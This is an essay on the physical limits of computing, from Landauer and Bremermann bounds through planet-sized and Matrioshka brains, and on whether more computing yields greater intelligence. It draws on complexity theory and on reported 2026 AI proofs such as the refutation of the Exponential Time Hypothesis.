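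*Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity limits a serial processor, which performs one step at a time, to about 10^43 bits per second, whatever its mass. A machine can exceed that rate only by working in parallel, and its parts then have to communicate. In the ultimate laptop, a bit could flip about 10^10 times while light crossed the litre. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would remove most of the communication delay without changing the total speed, but it would reduce the memory to 4×10^16 bits. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives a similar figure, 10^17 bits, as the storage limit for any kilogram, though by Lloyd's calculation a kilogram spread over a litre could hold far more.

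### How large a computer can be

A larger computer has more parts, but its signals travel further and it has less surface area per unit of volume for losing heat. In a post about planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg gives a formula for each problem.

Light takes 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R. If every part of a computer that size must receive a signal from every other part once per cycle, a cycle can't be shorter than that. An Earth-sized computer synchronized this way could therefore run at only about 25 cycles a second. At a billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a present chip, the computer's radius could be no more than 15 centimetres.

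Heat sets the other limit. A sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre produces (4/3)πR³P watts in total. Its surface can radiate 4πR²σT⁴ watts, where T is its temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10^-8 in standard units. Setting the two equal gives a maximum radius of 3σT⁴/P. Sandberg takes 3,600 kelvin as the temperature above which any molecular material melts. At that temperature, a sphere with the brain's power density, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, could have a radius of 2 kilometres. At the power density of present chips, the maximum would be 29 centimetres. At 300 kelvin, the sphere with the brain's power density could have a radius of only 10 centimetres, which would make it a little larger than a brain.

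Pumping coolant through the machine to large radiators would allow a bigger one, but the pipes take up space. In Sandberg's example, computing parts could fill less than 1 percent of a machine about a kilometre in size running at full speed. Running reversible circuits more slowly allows a larger machine that does more computing in total. Sandberg considers logic made from quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. At full speed, a passively cooled sphere of them could be 470 metres in radius. At 3 percent of that speed, each cubic metre gives off a thousandth as much heat, so the radius could be 470 kilometres. The larger sphere would have a billion times the volume and, even at the slower speed, would do about 30 million times as much computing.

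If someone turned an asteroid 50 kilometres in radius into a solid, passively cooled computer, light would cross it in a third of a millisecond. Signals take between a few milliseconds and a tenth of a second to cross a brain. The computer's parts could stay synchronised at 3,000 cycles a second, fifteen times the rate at which the fastest neurons fire, so delay would not prevent it from working as one mind.

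At 3,600 kelvin the asteroid could shed about 3×10^17 watts of heat, or 570 watts per cubic metre. Erasing a bit at that temperature releases at least 3.4×10^-20 joules, so the asteroid could erase about 10^37 bits a second. At ten erased bits per FLOP and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this would be enough for about 10^21 human brains, or a hundred billion for every person alive. The advantage comes entirely from size, since per litre the asteroid could erase about 300 times fewer bits than a brain's power supply would allow. It would also need nearly twice as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth provides.

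De Garis estimates that an asteroid could perform between 10^52 and 10^55 bit flips a second. The heat limit of 10^37 erasures a second would let at most one flip in 10^15 erase a bit at his lower figure, and one in 10^18 at the higher. He was right that such a machine would need reversible computing, but it would have to be almost perfectly reversible, with hardly any errors to erase. Reversible circuits also save energy by running slowly, whereas he wants each atom to flip every femtosecond. Extra radiators would raise the heat limit, but reaching even his lower figure would take 10^15 times the radiating surface.

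Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, sketches a much larger machine called Zeus. It is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Fusion reactors power it, and a surrounding shield carries the radiators. All the processors and memory are in an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick. Optical links fill the rest, which is more than 99.9 percent of the volume, even though only 1 percent of the connections run over long distances. The links take up so much room because a bigger machine has more parts to connect, over longer distances.

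*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) calculates that 90 percent of the sun's output could power about 10^47 bit erasures a second at 290 kelvin. That is ten billion times the asteroid's limit, but de Garis's single asteroid would still flip at least 100,000 times as many bits a second.

Robert Bradbury proposed in 1999 to use a star's energy more than once. In a Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, shells of computers surround the star, and each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury estimated in the mailing-list post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that the shells could use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, against about 30 percent for a single shell. He put the brain's thinking capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of all humanity. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he placed each shell as close to the star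 as it could be without melting, to shorten communication delays.

Nesting the shells of a Matrioshka brain adds nothing if its computers are ideal. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, shows that at the Landauer limit, the number of erasures depends on how much disorder the machine can add to the starlight before releasing it. That depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so one outer shell can do as much as a whole nest. If the shells convert energy imperfectly, the inner ones reduce the amount of computation. The one exception Wright allows is for computers that work far above the Landauer limit and need the same energy for each operation at any temperature, which can do more by reusing the energy. Five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin would then get about 3.6 times the star's output in useful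 work. Present chips behave more like this, so Matrioshka brains make most sense for builders whose computers are inefficient.

Adding mass helps little in either case. Once a shell surrounds the star, doubling the shell's mass raises the computing rate at the Landauer limit by only about 20 percent.

### One mind or a society of minds

The larger a machine is, the longer its parts wait to hear from one another:

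| Computer | Radius | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere with the brain's power density, at 3,600 K | 2 km | 13 microseconds |
| Asteroid | 50 km | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Earth-sized computer | 6,000 km | 0.04 seconds |
| Zeus | 9,000 km | 0.06 seconds |
| Shell at the Earth's distance from the sun | 150 million km | 17 minutes |

Sandberg (1999), in *Meme trace*, credits the idea of the Jupiter brain to Keith Henson, an engineer who had imagined turning the planet into computers that would run copies of himself. Henson later decided that minds on that scale wouldn't work. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he argues that a mind can't be "of one mind" if much of it doesn't know what is happening now. He also expects people who live as software to compete to think faster. At a million times human speed, a message traveling at the speed of light would take about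 a month of subjective time to get to the moon and back, and about 63 years to get to the far side of the Earth's orbit and back. Henson's figures, two months and 2,169 years, are too high.

If people want replies within two subjective seconds, a community at that speed can be at most 300 metres across. Henson puts it in the deep ocean for cooling and calculates that it could house 28 million minds.

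Robin Hanson reaches a milder version of this conclusion in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of emulations. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, the 0.13 seconds a signal takes to reach the other side of the Earth and return would feel like more than two minutes. Emulations that work together would therefore crowd into a few dense cities. To cool the cities, Hanson proposes pipes that branch like blood vessels, so that the cost of cooling each unit of volume rises only slowly as a city grows. Both Hanson and Henson are describing separate minds that want to hold conversations, rather than one large mind.

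Sandberg argues that a large system can cope with signal delays by being a hierarchy. Small parts work quickly and stay in step internally, and the whole coordinates them on a slower timescale. The whole system could perceive the universe as moving at a convenient speed, even while its fastest parts perceive it as frozen. In an Earth-sized machine, a part that ran a million times faster than a person would wait about eleven subjective hours for a signal to cross, which is slow for a conversation but fast enough to run a company by post.

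I think Sandberg has the stronger argument, except for minds that are both huge and fast, where Henson's objection applies. An Earth-sized computer's signal delay of 0.04 seconds is within the range found in a human brain, so the delay wouldn't prevent it from thinking as one mind at human speed.

Delay also doesn't settle whether the parts count as separate minds. Sandberg uses "Jupiter brain" for either a single intellect or a society, and the same hardware could run both.

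At larger scales, thoughts that involve the whole mind become very slow. A shell at the Earth's distance from the sun could have at most about 85 such thoughts a day, if each required a signal to cross the shell once. Delays would be longest in Moravec's thinking universe. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that the expansion of space will eventually cut off contact between distant parts of an intergalactic civilisation.

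### Computing over all of time

A slow mind could make up for its slowness by lasting longer. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could think forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a creature at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. It would then use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

Cooling down is not enough, because the maximum rate at which a creature can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its heat production does. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for a shrinking fraction of the time but radiating heat throughout. If its temperature falls as t^-p, where t is time and p is more than 1/3 but no more than 1/2, it has infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

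Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that this plan fails. The expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating, which would leave a faint background radiation at a constant temperature. Nothing can cool below that temperature without using energy, so each thought uses some minimum amount of energy and a finite supply runs out. They also object to hibernation in a universe without acceleration, because the alarm clock that wakes the sleeper needs power and must eventually break. Reversible computing doesn't solve the problem either, because a machine with finite memory must eventually erase something or repeat itself. Still, by their estimate, the available energy could support life with metabolisms like ours for more than 10^50 years.

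According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument could still work for analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of bits, but he accepted that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The physicist Frank Tipler had proposed that infinite computation could instead take place in a universe that stops expanding and collapses. The available energy and memory would grow without limit during the collapse, allowing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The observed acceleration of the expansion also counts against Tipler's proposal.

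Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy should wait to use it. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and in about 1.4 trillion years the cosmic background will have cooled from 3 kelvin to about 3×10^-30. A joule would then be enough for 10^30 times as many bit erasures. Even reversible computers would benefit, since they have to erase bits to correct errors. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because most of them are aestivating, or sleeping through the warm season.

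Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the hypothesis's thermodynamics. They point out that a computer can put its disorder into any matter that isn't yet in equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures, instead of the cosmic background. An engine running between the two bodies can power the erasing of bits and put the disorder into the colder body until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits this erases doesn't depend on the temperature of the background, so there is no gain in waiting for the background to cool.

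Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has good reason to start early, because stars and other matter lose usable order while nobody controls them.

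## Whether more computing makes a greater mind

Suppose a machine does a million times as much computing as a brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways it could surpass us. It could think as we do but faster, run a great many minds at once, or think better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

Once a program can think as well as a person, more hardware translates almost directly into more copies or faster thinking. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much computing can run a thousand copies, or one copy a thousand times faster if the hardware can carry out the steps quickly enough in sequence. Bostrom estimates that a mind 10,000 times faster than ours could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

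It takes a further argument to show that more computing would produce better thinking, not just faster or more thinking. A chimpanzee sped up a thousandfold would still not prove theorems, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. That could mean that a little more computing makes a mind much more capable, or that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain uses its computing power.

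Speed and numbers might be enough, though. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would amount to superintelligence.

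This would need only modest hardware. Doing ten years of work by 20,000 experts in one year would take 200,000 minds at human speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their arithmetic would use about 20 megawatts on 2025 chips, a fiftieth of the gigawatt that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Moving data would take more power, but identical copies can share each memory read. The harder requirement is a program that can do whatever an expert can do. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model would gain as much from working together as human specialists do, since a human team gets part of its strength from its members' differences.

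### The objection from complexity

Sceptics reply that hard problems would absorb any amount of extra computing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many important problems take exponential time, which means that the running time multiplies by a fixed factor each time the problem grows by one unit.
2. A much faster computer can therefore solve only slightly larger problems.
3. Intelligence therefore levels off, perhaps not far above the human level.

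The standard example is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any assignment meets them all. A computer that tries every assignment of n variables takes 2^n steps. Since 10^30 is about 2^100, a computer 10^30 times faster can handle only about 100 more variables in the same time. On the middle estimate, a machine running on the brain's 20 watts at the Landauer limit could do about 600,000 times as much computing as the brain, which would let it handle 19 more variables. Bremermann used the same arithmetic to argue for clever methods over more hardware.

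The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only one 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes him at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

By that rule, the team could not have built the AI in the first place. Suppose instead that a team of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2 in a year. In the next year, that machine can build one of intelligence 2.8, which can then build one of 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Intelligence would level off, as Naam says, but only because each machine gets one year and the same hardware. If the machines can take longer, intelligence can keep doubling without limit, though each doubling takes twice as long as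 the one before.

### What theorists have proved about hard problems

The sceptics' first step depends on the conjecture that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

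In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. In August 2026 the best known algorithm took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. With that algorithm, a computer 10^30 times faster could handle about 260 more variables, compared with about 100 more for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps.

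The hypothesis turned out to be false. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic soon followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Anthropic model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Both companies also translated their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof.

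In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT disproves the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n log log n/√(log n), which is slightly slower than n. A given increase in computer speed therefore lets the algorithm handle more additional variables the larger the problem already is, instead of a fixed number. The algorithm also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed one version or the other, so they no longer hold, though the problems may still be hard. The algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

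None of this makes a real computer faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculates that a problem must have at least 2^131071 variables, a number with more than 39,000 digits, before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. Lloyd estimates that the universe can hold only about 10^90 bits.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a result that points the other way. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers by multiplying entries together and adding the products. Anthropic's proof shows that any method using only addition and multiplication needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n-by-n table, where c is a constant. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method. The result is written VP ≠ VNP because it separates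 algebraic versions of P and NP that Leslie Valiant defined in the 1970s.

Computers can do more with bits than add and multiply numbers, so the ordinary question, P versus NP, stays open. Fortnow (2026) points out in *VP ≠ VNP* that a problem can be easy in its algebraic form and hard in its logical one. Quanta Magazine's weekly column, *Transformation*, confirmed on 3 December that P versus NP was unsettled. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96 after the November proofs.

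### Hard problems in practice

Even if P and NP differ, it doesn't follow that intelligence levels off. Branwen breaks the argument for such a limit into eight steps and disputes the first five. His main reply is that complexity theory usually describes the difficulty of solving the worst case of a general problem exactly, while an intelligent agent usually faces ordinary cases and can accept a good approximation.

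The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through n cities. Exact methods known to work on every case take roughly 2^n steps, far too many for a few hundred cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05 percent of the best possible for 1.9 million places around the world. Planning programs also routinely solve puzzles like 3-SAT with millions of variables, although no computer could try every combination.

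Chess is an even clearer case, because theorists have proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Yet computers beat every human player without playing perfectly. Naam's own example was the chemistry of large molecules. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known ones, without simulating the physics exactly.

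Encryption depends on other problems that are hard in typical cases. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no published method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A far greater mind might be no better at this than we are. But Branwen notes that spy agencies seldom attack the mathematics, because they can steal the keys, tamper with the hardware or exploit mistakes in the software. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory gives no practical bounds on what AI can do. That claim is too strong, because an AI that could not get the keys would still have to break the code.

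Branwen also argues that two minds can face the same exponential problem and still differ greatly, because one has better code or faster hardware. This reply works better for moderately hard problems. A thousandfold speed advantage allows a problem about 32 times larger if the time to solve a problem with n variables grows as n², but only about ten more variables if it grows as 2^n.

Small advantages can still decide contests. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, observes that machines would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not solutions to every hard problem. Complexity also limits human brains, but it did not stop people from outdoing every other animal.

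### Limits far above the human level

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence:

- Physics sets limits on speed, heat and memory, including the Landauer limit and Bremermann's limit.
- Experiments that no one can simulate accurately take as long as they take.
- Building things requires time, energy and materials.
- Nobody can measure the world perfectly, which limits prediction and control.
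- Some problems need impractical amounts of computing.
- Some questions have no answer that logic or any program can reach.

These limits are real, but we cannot tell from them whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. Computers can already take in several books in seconds, and we can copy their programs and memories exactly. More computing increases these advantages, while a brain stays the same size.

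The report's evidence on the quality of a single mind is more mixed. It describes AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates those weights as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is the best possible agent by one measure, average performance over all such environments. No computer can run AIXI, but some programs approximate it and improve with more computing.

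This supports the fourth premise in principle, but it leaves open how much computing each improvement requires. In the simplest approximations, equal steps in intelligence require rapidly growing amounts of computing. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess. Most of the gains come from searching better, with good guesses about where to look and shortcuts for judging a position without playing it out. Extra computing therefore helps a good program much more than a bad one.

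### How fast, as opposed to how far

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a separate objection, the "complexity brake", in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). As scientists learn more about something as complicated as the brain, each further advance requires more specialised knowledge and more intricate theories. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress in understanding human intelligence, and thought faster hardware would be of little use without that understanding.

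Kurzweil replied that the brain's design has to be simpler than it looks, because the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. He also denied that software improves slowly. Computers solved one benchmark problem in production planning about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors sped up the solution about 1,000 times, and better algorithms sped it up a further 43,000 times.

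Both sides were arguing about timing. Allen and Greaves accepted that machines might one day far exceed us, so their brake would delay superintelligence without limiting how intelligent machines could eventually become. The brake also applied mainly to building AI from an understanding of how the brain thinks. Developers instead trained today's AI models on enormous amounts of text, which didn't require that understanding.

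The growing effort needed to keep improving technology is a broader brake on progress, and harder to dismiss. Research by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, found that keeping up the pace of improvement in chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together raise the effective supply of computing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of artificial researchers would grow 18-fold in a little over a year. But these researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built.

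### The evidence from 2026

The models of 2026 provide a test of how much capability depends on computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that successive Anthropic models kept getting better at predicting text, as measured before the later stages of their training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that this does not rule out the largest ones having used more.

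If a human brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. Training most of Anthropic's 2026 models took at most about 10^26 operations, or a hundred times as many. At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, the two amounts would be about equal. Physical limits had little effect on what these models could do.

These figures complicate the fourth premise but don't refute it. Capability depends on more than the amount of computing, since better algorithms get more from the same amount. But researchers find those algorithms partly by running experiments, which require computing, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These results also show no sign of the complexity brake, even if each step takes more resources than the last, as Dettmers argues.

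The strongest evidence that machines can think better, and not just faster, comes from mathematics. AI settled the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for 27 years, and Valiant's conjecture, which had stood for 47. Specialists had spent a lot of time on both, so speed alone does not easily explain why AI settled them first. Aaronson describes another result from November, in which three computer scientists published the first non-random algorithm that finds the lowest-weight set of links connecting all the points of a network in time proportional to the network's size. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

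This evidence has gaps. Writing ten million words at a thousand an hour would take a person about five years of working days, so quantity still played a part. Most specialists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and probably few of them had spent years trying to refute it.

The proofs also leave open whether AI can form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained only on the science known before Newton could have worked out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, though they think large groups of AI systems might still far exceed human abilities. Anthropic's proof that VP and VNP differ doesn't settle the question, since it combines a variant of a known algebraic theory with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique.

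Mathematics also has an advantage over most other work, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Genewein and colleagues expect the lack of good tests to be a serious obstacle elsewhere, especially once AI systems surpass people's ability to judge the results. A company's strategy or a peace treaty may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about why.
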